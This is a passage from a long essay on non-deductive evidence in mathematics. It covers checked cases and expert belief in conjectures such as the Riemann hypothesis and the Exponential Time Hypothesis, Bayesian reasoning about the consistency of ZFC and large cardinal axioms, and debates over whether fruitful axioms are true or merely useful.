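In *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, Paseau (2023) examines whether evidence from checked cases is worthless when all the numbers checked are relatively small. The main example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which was still unproved when Paseau wrote. Computers have confirmed it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. The bias towards small numbers probably strengthens this evidence, because small numbers have the fewest chances to satisfy the conjecture. Based on the density of the primes, a typical even number up to 2N should be the sum of two primes in about N/(2 ln² N) ways, which is more than 500 trillion at the limit of the search. Calculations support the trend, as even numbers from 100,000 upward seem to have at least 500 ways each. If there is a counterexample, it should therefore be among the small numbers,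 which have already been checked.

Mathematicians have also proved weaker versions of Goldbach's conjecture. Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that every odd number from 7 upward is the sum of three primes, and exceptions to the conjecture itself, if there are any, make up a vanishing fraction of the even numbers. Paseau argues that evidence from checking cases usually comes with other evidence like this. But small cases aren't always the hardest. Any odd perfect number (one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors) must exceed 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so checking smaller numbers tells us little about whether one exists.

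Paseau also gives a general argument against distrusting small cases. Suppose that checking more cases always increases the support for a conjecture, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. As we check 0, 1, 2 and so on, the support keeps rising but cannot pass 1, so it approaches a limit. Nearly all the support that checking can provide therefore comes from the cases up to some number N.

But the argument does not show how large N is or whether the limit is anywhere near 1. In the comparison of π(x) with li(x), checking up to 10¹⁹ was not nearly enough. Paseau accepts that the argument works against only some forms of scepticism. A sceptic may think that small numbers are special, that larger cases always count for more, or that no single range of numbers represents the rest.

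The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked more generally in 2023 what makes mathematicians believe unproved statements. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes two of the principles he proposed: outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason, and so do apparent miracles. If a huge even number was expected to be a sum of two primes in 500 trillion different ways but could not be written as one at all, that would be an outrageous coincidence, so there would have to be a reason for it. Experience and intuition suggest there is none, so we should believe Goldbach's conjecture.

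Most of the uncertainty lies in the claim that there is no hidden reason. Even a pattern that has a reason may not continue forever. Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that, as one counts upwards, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so if primes and their powers together split evenly between the two remainders, more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that mathematicians did not recognize this explanation for many decades. The squares explain why remainder 3 is usually ahead, but remainder 1 takes the lead at 26,861.

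### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is about the waves in the error of li(x). Each wave comes from a zero of the Riemann zeta function, a point in the complex plane where the function equals 0. The real part of the zero determines how fast the wave grows. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that produce these waves have real part ½, which would keep the error as small as possible, roughly √x. An equivalent statement is that M(x) eventually stays below every power of x with an exponent greater than ½. The coin-tossing model, which counted against the Mertens conjecture, predicts this and so supported the Riemann hypothesis.

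There is a good deal of other evidence for the hypothesis. Computers have confirmed it for more than 12 trillion zeros. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least two-fifths of all the zeros have real part ½. André Weil proved an analogous statement in the 1940s for curves over finite number systems, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in 1974. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) argues that such analogies can rationally raise mathematicians' confidence, although a good analogy can still mislead.

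Consequences of the hypothesis had also been proved later without it, which supports it in the way that Borel determinacy supports measurable cardinals. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and Littlewood used a generalized form of the hypothesis to show that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result without the hypothesis in 1937.

Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many published theorems that assume it. But Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he thought it was false. Doubters had a serious argument that the zeros already checked could mislead, because some of the relevant quantities grow so slowly that even trillions of zeros might not show their eventual behaviour.

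On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalized form. The Lean community announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Theorems that had assumed either form of the hypothesis now hold without that assumption. The analogy with curves over finite number systems proved useful as well as correct, because the new argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov had used for those curves.

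Experts judged the truth of the Riemann hypothesis much better than they judged when someone would prove it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Similarly, in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) was not surprised that another of that autumn's theorems, about patterns in coloured numbers, was true, only that anyone had proved it.

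### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables, or their negations, to be true. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps, and cleverer algorithms had reduced this only to about 1.31ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. This is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n, such as n³.

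Researchers adopted the hypothesis because it implied so many other hardness results, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For example, it implies that trying every group of k people is essentially the best way to find k people in a large network who all know one another. A stronger version of the hypothesis, for longer conditions, explained why no one had found faster algorithms for several other problems. This is extrinsic justification in the earlier sense, because a short statement accounted for many separate observations.

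The direct evidence was that people had tried to find better algorithms and failed. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, wrote that after more than 50 years the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, and that it was reasonable to conjecture that the problem was really that hard. Experts believed the hypothesis without being certain of it. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of the stronger version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted a list of reasons for such beliefs, later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch described the Exponential Time Hypothesis as "widely believed", mainly giving as reasons that many people had failed to find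 a faster algorithm and that Gasarch thought there wasn't one.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both versions, with a proof in Lean. Its running time is 2 to the power of a constant times

n × (log log n)/√(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n tends to 0, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving the constant aside, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and reaches 0.13 only when n has about 3,000 digits. This is another form of size bias. The hypothesis fails only for inputs far larger than anyone could test, so experiments would not have shown that it was false.

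Paseau counts the judgement of other experts as further evidence for a conjecture. In this case the experts' agreement added little, because they were mostly relying on the same failure to find an algorithm. Once Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali knew that an algorithm existed, they posted simpler proofs within days.

The hardness results that depended on the hypothesis have lost its support, but Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The refutation also does not affect P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow still firmly believes it, because P = NP would let an efficient algorithm find a solution hidden in a mostly unstructured search space. Gasarch gave a similar reason in the draft, that an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Gasarch found this more convincing than the long record of failure,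 and regretted having no such argument for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that algorithms can achieve or approach arbitrarily closely. It is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. Volker Strassen lowered the upper bound to 2.81 in 1969, and later work had reduced it to 2.371177 before October 2026, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). Nobody had proved that ω is greater than 2.

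Many researchers expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be exactly 2, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The known upper bound had fallen many times, 2 was a natural stopping place, and nobody knew of an obstacle to reaching it. There was also indirect evidence from Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, who showed in 1990 that a positive answer to a question about finite sets would give ω = 2, but others later showed that a well-known conjecture implied a negative answer. Fewer results depended on this expectation than on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since computer scientists usually stated running times in terms of ω without assuming a value for it.

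OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. The first proof used the theory of polynomial multiplication and did not construct an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave an explicit one. The second proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm did better than 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

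The history of the upper bounds was a poor guide to the answer. Progress had slowed near 2.37, and Maier suggests that the true value explains why. But 2.37 is well above 9/4, and by 2015 researchers had shown that the standard method had limits that a different method could avoid. After the October result, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the new method could not get below 9/4 either. The true value turned out to be 9/4, but before November nobody could have known this from the barrier alone.

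### What the outcomes suggest about axioms

These few outcomes do not give a success rate for mathematical judgement. People remember the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis because they were famous, and AI has settled only some of the problems people have tried it on. For example, OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received for its October release (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). The solved problems may not be representative of the rest.

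The form of a conjecture also affects whether we are likely to see it proved or refuted. Gasarch found that only one of four favourite hardness assumptions had survived. AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two similar claims, and had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. One fast algorithm is enough to refute any of the three claims that fell. Proving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have required proving P ≠ NP, and nobody knows how to prove the other two kinds of lower bound for all algorithms. The Unique Games Conjecture is only the claim that a certain problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, which one can prove by translating other problems into it. So even if most hardness assumptions are true, the ones that get settled soon may be mostly false.

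Large cardinal axioms have a similar asymmetry. ZFC may refute one of them, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove any of them consistent. The asymmetry therefore doesn't settle how much more credible an axiom becomes by going unrefuted for a long time. Mathematicians also have no agreed test of whether a consistent axiom is true. They settle a conjecture by proving or refuting it from axioms they already accept, whereas V = L and projective determinacy (PD) may each be consistent with ZFC.

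The Riemann hypothesis had support from a probabilistic model, from proved analogues and from consequences that mathematicians confirmed independently. Axioms mostly lack support from a probabilistic model, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* says it is hard to tell whether even consistency statements have such plausibility arguments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a closer comparison for axioms, but a less reassuring one. Researchers had organized a whole field around it, experts had failed for decades to refute it, and most of its important consequences were lower bounds that nobody could check independently. Much of the case for projective determinacy is of the same kind, although large cardinals have also passed independent tests such as Borel determinacy.

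## Evidence that a theory is consistent

ZFC cannot prove that a large cardinal axiom is consistent unless ZFC is itself inconsistent, so confidence in the axiom's consistency has to rest on other evidence. Consistency matters even to people who doubt that infinite sets exist, because a consistent theory proves no false statements within a large class of statements about whole numbers.

### What consistency guarantees

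Suppose a consistent theory T contains elementary arithmetic and proves a universal arithmetical statement, which says that every whole number has some mechanically checkable property P.

1. If the statement were false, some particular number n would lack P.
2. A finite calculation would show this. T can reproduce any such calculation, so T would prove that n lacks P.
3. T also proves that every number has P, and therefore that n has P. So T would be inconsistent.

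The statement is therefore true. The argument doesn't require T's axioms to be true or the infinite sets they mention to exist. Fermat's Last Theorem has this form, since anyone can check by calculation that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for given positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form. So someone who thinks infinite sets are a fiction still has reason to believe the new theorem if they think the axioms behind Lean are consistent.

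The guarantee does not cover statements that a number with some property exists. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with not-Con(ZFC), but this theory wrongly proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. The Laver tables give a less artificial example. The axiom I3 implies that the period of the first row exceeds 16 in some table. If this were false, no calculation with individual tables would reveal it, because there would always be larger tables to try. Knowing that I3 is consistent with ZFC would therefore not be enough to conclude that the period ever exceeds 16.

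### Hilbert's aim without Hilbert's proof

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to use this guarantee to end the disputes about infinite sets. He divided mathematics into a "real" part, roughly calculations with whole numbers and universal statements about them, and an "ideal" part that included everything about infinite sets. Ideal mathematics would be a tool for proving real theorems, and Hilbert wanted to show that the tool was safe by proving its consistency with real methods alone. Gödel's second theorem seems to rule this out, because if real mathematics cannot prove even its own consistency, it cannot prove the consistency of something stronger.

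A stronger theory can often prove that a weaker one is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in the type theory behind Lean that ZF is consistent. The only added assumption is that every statement is either true or false, though many had expected the proof to also need some form of the axiom of choice. But the result reassures only people who already trust Lean's type theory. As Paseau points out, a proof in a stronger system only shifts the question to whether that system is consistent.

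Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent is more informative. Apart from elementary arithmetic, it assumes only that the ordinal ε0 is well-ordered, in the sense that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε0 decreases forever. Nobody has a comparable proof for ZFC.

In *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence*, Paseau argues that Gödel's theorem defeats Hilbert's demand for a consistency proof but not his underlying aim of having good reason to trust ideal mathematics, which inductive evidence can provide. Even a proof would not have given certainty, because proofs can contain mistakes, and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays admitted that oversights were especially likely in this kind of work. Hilbert himself took it for granted in 1900 that the theory of the real numbers was consistent, long before anyone could claim a proof.

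As Paseau acknowledges, Hilbert would have rejected this defence because he wanted reliability established once and for all. A new discovery can always overturn inductive evidence. Its strength depends on how often, and how quickly, mathematicians have found contradictions in systems they took seriously.

### Systems that failed

Leading logicians proposed each of the following systems, and each turned out to be inconsistent.

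| System | Proposed | Refuted | Source of the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1902, by Russell | Russell's paradox |
| Alonzo Church's foundation for logic | 1932 | 1935, by Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser | A version of Richard's paradox, about numbers that can be defined |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1942, by Rosser | The Burali-Forti paradox, about the set of all ordinals |
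| William Reinhardt's axiom, added to ZFC | 1967 | 1971, by Kunen | A theorem about infinite sets that depends on the axiom of choice |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | 1972, by Jean-Yves Girard | A version of the Burali-Forti paradox for types |

The Burali-Forti paradox is that if all the ordinals formed a set, their ordering would correspond to an ordinal, which would have to be larger than every ordinal. Martin-Löf's system contained a type of all types, which allowed Girard to reproduce this reasoning. Martin-Löf had argued that the system was consistent, but his argument also relied on a type of all types. A consistency proof is of little use if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the system.

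Logicians salvaged much of these failed systems. Church kept the part of his system that dealt with functions, which is now called the lambda calculus, and he and Rosser proved it consistent in 1936. Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a hierarchy of larger and larger types, and Lean uses a similar hierarchy.

In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician who had long doubted the principle of induction, announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Other mathematicians found a subtle flaw, which Nelson readily accepted, and he withdrew the claim (Klowden and Tao, 2026, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*). The question could be settled quickly, even though the claim contradicted what most mathematicians believed, because everyone agreed on what would count as a proof.

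Another of Quine's systems, New Foundations, which he proposed in 1937, turned out to be consistent. It allows a property to determine a set only if the property's variables can be numbered so that y's number is one more than x's wherever "x is a member of y" occurs. The property "x is not a member of x" fails this condition, which blocks Russell's paradox. But "x = x" satisfies it, so there is a set of all sets. This conflicts with the iterative conception, and nobody had a comparably clear picture of what the theory describes. In 1953 Ernst Specker showed that the theory disproves the axiom of choice. Its consistency remained an open question until 2024, when Sky Wilshaw finished formalizing a proof by Randall Holmes in Lean.

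A second proof followed in November 2026. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), GPT-6 Astra found the main idea and Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the Lean code. The proof shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a variant that allows objects other than sets and includes an axiom of infinity. Ronald Jensen had shown in 1969 that such variants are consistent if some modest theories are, so New Foundations is much weaker than ZFC. The same work produced a 192-state Turing machine that halts only if New Foundations is inconsistent. ZFC can prove that this machine runs forever but, unless ZF is inconsistent, cannot prove the same of the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF.

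### What a century without a contradiction shows

ZFC took roughly its present form in the 1920s, and in about a hundred years nobody has found a contradiction in it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for extrapolating from such a record. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of producing a contradiction, and that before the first year every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without a contradiction, the probability that the next m years will also be free of one is

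(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With n and m both equal to 100, this is 101/201, or about 50%. As m increases, the probability tends to 0, so according to the rule someone is certain to find a contradiction eventually. But this only reflects the starting assumption that p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, which gives each single value probability 0. If ZFC is consistent, p is exactly 0, so the rule gives consistency probability 0 from the outset, and no amount of evidence can change that.

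A better calculation starts by assigning some probability to ZFC being consistent. Let h be the probability that nobody would have found a contradiction by now if ZFC were inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, that probability is 1, because there is no contradiction to find. By Bayes's rule, the fact that nobody has found one multiplies the odds of inconsistency by h. Starting from even odds, the probability that ZFC is inconsistent falls from 1/2 to h/(1 + h). The table also shows the result for higher and lower starting odds.

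| Chance h that a contradiction would have stayed hidden | Inconsistency 10% likely at first | 50% likely at first | 90% likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

If we start with even odds that the theory is consistent and set h at 5%, the probability of another century without a contradiction is at least 95%, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule.

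The starting odds are largely a matter of opinion, and the clean record affects the result only through h, the chance that an inconsistent theory would have gone this long without anyone finding a contradiction. More years lower h only if people could have found a contradiction in that time, had there been one. Suppose a quarter of the inconsistent theories that resemble ZFC had contradictions too long for anyone ever to write down. Then h could never fall below 25%, and someone who began with even odds could never get the probability of inconsistency below 20%.

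Paseau similarly uses Bayes's rule to defend evidence from checked cases, but grants that ordinary probability theory does not fit mathematics well, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If ZFC is inconsistent, a finite derivation shows it, so a reasoner who followed this theory perfectly would have been certain of the inconsistency from the beginning. The calculation is about people who have not yet worked out all the consequences of their assumptions.

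### Could a contradiction have stayed hidden?

The systems in the table of failures lasted between one and nine years, which suggests that h is small for a theory that has lasted a century. Paseau adds that the classic paradoxes of set theory take only a line or two to derive. But the table includes only systems whose contradictions somebody found. It omits any system in wide use that has an undiscovered contradiction, and such systems would make h larger.

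Computability theory gives another reason for caution, because it implies that some inconsistent theories have no contradiction short enough for anyone to write down, although the known examples are artificial. If a program could calculate, from any finite list of axioms, a length within which any contradiction must appear, we could decide whether the list was consistent by checking every proof up to that length. Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every list.

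Two conjectures from the previous section show that a contradiction in natural assumptions can also go unnoticed for a long time. ZFC together with the Mertens conjecture is inconsistent, but it took 88 years to refute the conjecture. ZFC together with the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also inconsistent, and researchers derived results from it for 27 years without noticing. Neither conjecture was meant as a foundation for mathematics, and mathematicians had reasons to doubt the first, but experts can evidently work from inconsistent assumptions for decades.

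People have at least deliberately looked for contradictions in ZFC. Zermelo chose the original axioms to avoid the known paradoxes, and logicians then tried to reconstruct those paradoxes in the new system. Paseau considers the failure of a deliberate search much better evidence of consistency than not happening to find a contradiction while doing other work. One might object, as with size bias, that people have tried only the simpler proofs. Paseau replies that proofs have no natural numerical order, and that all scientific evidence comes from what is accessible to us. This reply is less convincing for proofs than for most scientific evidence, because in some inconsistent theories every proof of a contradiction is known to be very long.

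Knowledge of how the axioms work together is better evidence than survival alone, because it limits where a contradiction could be.

- ZFC without the axiom of infinity is consistent if PA is.
- ZFC without replacement holds in the level Vω+ω, which is low in the hierarchy of sets and comparatively easy to understand.
- Gödel's L shows that adding the axiom of choice to ZF cannot introduce a contradiction.

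So unless one of the weaker theories is itself inconsistent, any contradiction in ZFC must depend on infinity and replacement together.

L provides more evidence than this. If ZFC were inconsistent, the theory of L would be inconsistent too, since all the axioms of ZFC hold in L. Set theorists understand L so well that they can answer almost any question they ask about it. According to Paseau, they are convinced that a contradiction in ZFC would have shown up there. Each time they work out the same fact about L in two ways, the answers could disagree, and so far they never have. A detailed theory allows many such checks, including in areas nobody would otherwise have explored, so this agreement lowers h much more than another decade of ordinary use would.

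Inner models provide the same kind of evidence for measurable cardinals and for many Woodin cardinals. At the Gödel centenary conference in 2006, Woodin promised that if anyone found a contradiction in ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, he would resign his professorship and ask that it go to that person. Set theorists do not yet have such a detailed inner model for a supercompact cardinal, so confidence in the axiom that one exists, and in stronger axioms such as I3, depends more on the fact that no one has found a contradiction and on connections with other axioms.

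Paseau thinks the strongest evidence that ZFC is consistent may be the iterative conception. Theories that describe a picture as clear as this one have usually turned out to be consistent. Someone who thinks the picture corresponds to nothing real can still take its coherence as evidence, since a story can be coherent without being true. Frege's system is at most a weak counterexample, because only a handful of logicians had studied it before Russell found the contradiction. New Foundations lacked such a picture and is consistent, so the lack of one does not show that a theory is inconsistent.

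### Kunen's theorem

Of the failed axioms, Reinhardt's most closely resembles current large cardinal axioms. Mohammd, in *Contributions to the Theory of Large Cardinals Beyond Choice*, describes it as the natural limit of a general pattern in which larger cardinals correspond to elementary embeddings of V into classes M that resemble V more closely. In 1967 Reinhardt proposed taking M to be V itself. Nothing in the pattern suggests that this last step fails.

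Kunen's refutation begins with an elementary embedding j of V into itself with critical point κ. Let λ be the limit of the sequence κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Applying j to this sequence only removes its first term, so j(λ) = λ.

1. The axiom of choice provides a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite set of ordinals below λ. It has a remarkable property: if A is any set of λ ordinals below λ, then f takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A.
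2. By elementarity, j(f) has the same property.
3. Let A be the set of all ordinals j(α) for α below λ. It has λ members, so j(f) assigns the value κ to some countably infinite subset s of A.
4. Because s is countable, it equals j(t) for some countable set t of ordinals below λ. So j(f) assigns to s the value j(f(t)), which belongs to A.
5. But κ does not belong to A. The embedding leaves every ordinal below κ where it is and sends κ and all larger ordinals to ordinals above κ. This is a contradiction.

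Only the first step, constructing f, uses the axiom of choice, to choose one set from each group of countable sets that agree from some point on. The proof is short, but someone had to see that an existing theorem about infinite sets was relevant to elementary embeddings. The argument fails for I3, because f first appears at a level above Vλ, where an I3 embedding is not defined.

### Large cardinals without the axiom of choice

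Nobody knows whether Reinhardt's axiom is consistent with ZF, which does not include the axiom of choice. The critical point of an embedding of V into itself is called a Reinhardt cardinal. Around 1990 Woodin defined a stronger notion, the Berkeley cardinal, and asked students in a graduate course to look for a contradiction using ZF alone. Mohammd reports that no one has found a contradiction.

Bagaria, Koellner and Woodin (2019) showed in *Large cardinals beyond choice* that these axioms belong to a hierarchy, and were surprised that it appeared highly ordered. Mohammd has since connected Berkeley cardinals with Vopěnka's principle, an older axiom about embeddings between structures. These results are the beginning of a structure theory, but they provide much less assurance than L does for ZFC. They describe what follows if the cardinals exist, rather than a model that set theorists already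 understand, and those consequences could look orderly for some time even if the theory were inconsistent.

The weakest axioms of this kind have better evidence of consistency than the rest. Kunen's proof shows that ZFC rules out an elementary embedding of Vλ+2 into itself that moves some set. Farmer Schlutzenberg has shown that if ZFC is consistent with I0, then ZF is consistent with such an embedding. No similar result is known for embeddings of Vλ+3 into itself.

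There is also some evidence against the stronger axioms. Bagaria and colleagues explain that if the choiceless cardinals are consistent, Woodin's conjecture about Ultimate-L is false. A proof of the conjecture would therefore show that these cardinals are inconsistent, and anyone who finds the conjecture plausible has a reason to expect that they are. Lücke and Poveda (2026), in *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals*, derive further consequences that can be tested within ZFC. For example, if ZF is consistent with one especially strong choiceless cardinal, then ZFC is consistent with a regular cardinal below which ultraexacting cardinals are very densely packed. A weak form of the HOD conjecture implies that ZFC rules out such a regular cardinal.

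Some set theorists have tried to find a contradiction directly. In December 2017, McCallum's *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent* presented a proof of Kunen's theorem in ZF. It did not settle the question, which Bagaria and colleagues still described as open in 2019.

In January 2026, *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* (McCallum 2026) presented a new argument that ZF rules out embeddings of Vλ+3 into itself that move some set, even if they preserve only fairly simple statements. This would eliminate Reinhardt cardinals and everything above them. The argument uses forcing to build a structure in which one can choose a set from each of Kunen's groups without assuming the axiom of choice, and then repeats Kunen's argument there. It has to fail for Vλ+2, since otherwise it would also refute I0, and McCallum identifies the step that needs the extra level. McCallum revised the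 paper in February, but set theorists have not treated the question as closed. In September 2026, Lücke and Poveda still counted the consistency of choiceless cardinals among the central open problems of set theory.

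## Whether a fruitful axiom is true or only useful

Good evidence that an axiom is consistent doesn't settle whether it is true. V = L and projective determinacy (PD) contradict each other, yet ZFC is probably consistent with each of them. Most set theorists who choose between them prefer PD, because of what it implies and how well it fits with other axioms. Philosophers disagree about whether such advantages are reasons to believe an axiom or only to use it.

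### The comparison with physics

Gödel was a realist about sets. He thought they exist independently of us, and every statement about them is true or false whether or not ZFC settles it. A realist can treat axioms like laws of physics, which physicists believe because they account for observations, even when the laws are not self-evident. In a 1944 passage quoted in Heron's *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*, Gödel makes this comparison, credits it to Russell, and likens simple logical truths to sense perceptions.

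Realism easily explains an axiom's success. If measurable cardinals exist, it is no surprise that Martin reached the right answer about Borel games by assuming them. But consistency explains this particular success equally well, because every axiom consistent with ZFC passes tests of that kind.

The comparison also assumes that mathematicians have something like agreed observations, which *Intuition and Observation* disputes. It argues that scientists almost all accept the same observations, while mathematicians openly disagree about the intuitions that axioms are supposed to account for. In an extreme case that Heron mentions, the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman finds the power set axiom self-evident, while the logician Solomon Feferman thought its negation was self-evident. The objection is weak for sums like 2 + 2 = 4, which nobody disputes, but PD's distinctive consequences concern sets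 about which few people have firm intuitions.

### Maddy on mathematical depth

Maddy agrees with Gödel that consequences justify axioms, but she does not think this justification needs a theory of what sets are. In her 2011 book *Defending the Axioms*, she argues that it is an objective matter which concepts and axioms lead to "deep" mathematics. We do not decide, for example, that the axiom of choice has many equivalent forms and matters in many fields. The whole mathematical community could therefore be mistaken if it missed a deep method or followed a shallow fashion.

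Maddy describes two attitudes that fit this picture. A Thin Realist says sets exist, accepts set theory's account of them, and asks nothing further. An Arealist sees no good reason to say sets exist, because pure mathematics does not use the methods by which people confirm existence and truth. Both accept the same axioms for the same reasons, and Maddy thinks mathematical practice is compatible with either attitude. If she is right, set theorists can choose axioms without first deciding whether they are discovering truths or building a good theory.

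On her view, a Thin Realist still holds that the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or definitely false, even if nobody ever finds or appreciates the axiom that would settle it. Heron points out that this requires a single collection of axioms to be the best, whatever anyone thinks of it.

### Axioms as instruments

Feferman thought that realism is justified for arithmetic but not for much beyond it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position he developed, predicativism. A predicativist accepts the whole numbers as a definite structure, in which every arithmetical statement is true or false. But most of set theory depends on the collection of all subsets of an infinite set, and a predicativist thinks no single conception of set underlies it. On this view, the axioms of set theory may be useful, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are true.

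William Tait, whom Barton and colleagues quote, argued that an axiom's success cannot show that it is true of the sets that the iterative conception describes. He gave the example of "points at infinity", which geometers often add as the places where parallel lines meet. These points simplify many theorems, but that does not show that Euclidean space contains them. Tait was not an instrumentalist, since he thought that axioms could be true if they followed from the iterative conception.

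Instrumentalists need to explain why axioms they consider only useful give correct answers. For universal arithmetical statements, the axioms' consistency is enough, as the previous section explained. This also helps instrumentalists answer an apparent counterexample from Harvey Friedman, who has searched for statements about finite objects that ZFC cannot prove. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (Cheng, 2026) reviews this search. Some of the statements imply that ZFC is consistent with a huge cardinal, which is stronger than implying that it is consistent with a supercompact one. In 2025 Friedman announced a universal arithmetical statement that implies the consistency of certain weaker large cardinals. But elementary arithmetic proves this statement from their consistency alone, so someone can accept it without believing that the cardinals exist. Feferman also doubted that such examples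 were natural, because Friedman had designed them for logical purposes.

Other arithmetical statements are harder for instrumentalists. One is I3's prediction about the Laver tables, which could be false even if I3 is consistent. On Feferman's own view, the prediction is definitely true or definitely false. To rely on I3 for this prediction, we must trust that I3's arithmetical consequences are true. That requires more than believing I3 is consistent, but less than believing the embeddings exist.

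### Many universes

Hamkins is also a realist, but about many universes of sets. On his multiverse view, there are different concepts of set, each with its own universe, and the continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others. Kant (2025), in *The Multiverse View and Set-Theoretic Practice*, explains that Hamkins argues mainly from what set theorists do. Since the 1960s they have used forcing to build a wide variety of universes, and they know many of these in detail. Hamkins predicts that set theorists will refuse to call an axiom true if it settles the continuum hypothesis, because they have too much experience of universes where the opposite answer holds.

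The most radical pluralists would accept every consistent theory as legitimate, including PA with not-Con(PA), the statement that PA is inconsistent. This looks self-defeating, because the reason for thinking that theory consistent is that PA is consistent, which contradicts one of its axioms. Cheng replies that radical pluralists need only say that a theory is legitimate *if* it is consistent. But this view gives mathematicians no reason to prefer one consistent theory to another, and they plainly have such preferences.

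Most people therefore think that there are right answers up to some level and leave the matter open above it. Koellner argues that there are right answers about projective sets, but does not rule out pluralism about the continuum hypothesis. Cheng applies a graded approach to arithmetic, asking how strong our reasons are for adding a statement A to PA instead of its negation. The answer depends on what it takes to prove A:

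- If ZFC proves A, we have decisive reasons to add it.
- If the proof needs only large cardinals that are compatible with V = L, the reasons are still strong.
- If the proof needs measurable cardinals or larger ones, the reasons are weaker, and for huge cardinals they are not decisive at present.

Cheng calls this non-pluralism. When the reasons don't decide between two answers, Cheng recommends agnosticism, which allows that one of them may be right, whereas a pluralist says that both are equally good.

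The grading fits arithmetic because natural theories apparently don't contradict one another about arithmetic. Meadows argued for this from the way set theorists match such theories with large cardinals. Someone who doubts a universal arithmetical statement derived from huge cardinals is mostly doubting that huge cardinals are consistent. The continuum hypothesis is different, because adding it to ZFC gives a theory of the same strength as adding its negation.

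### How much depends on us

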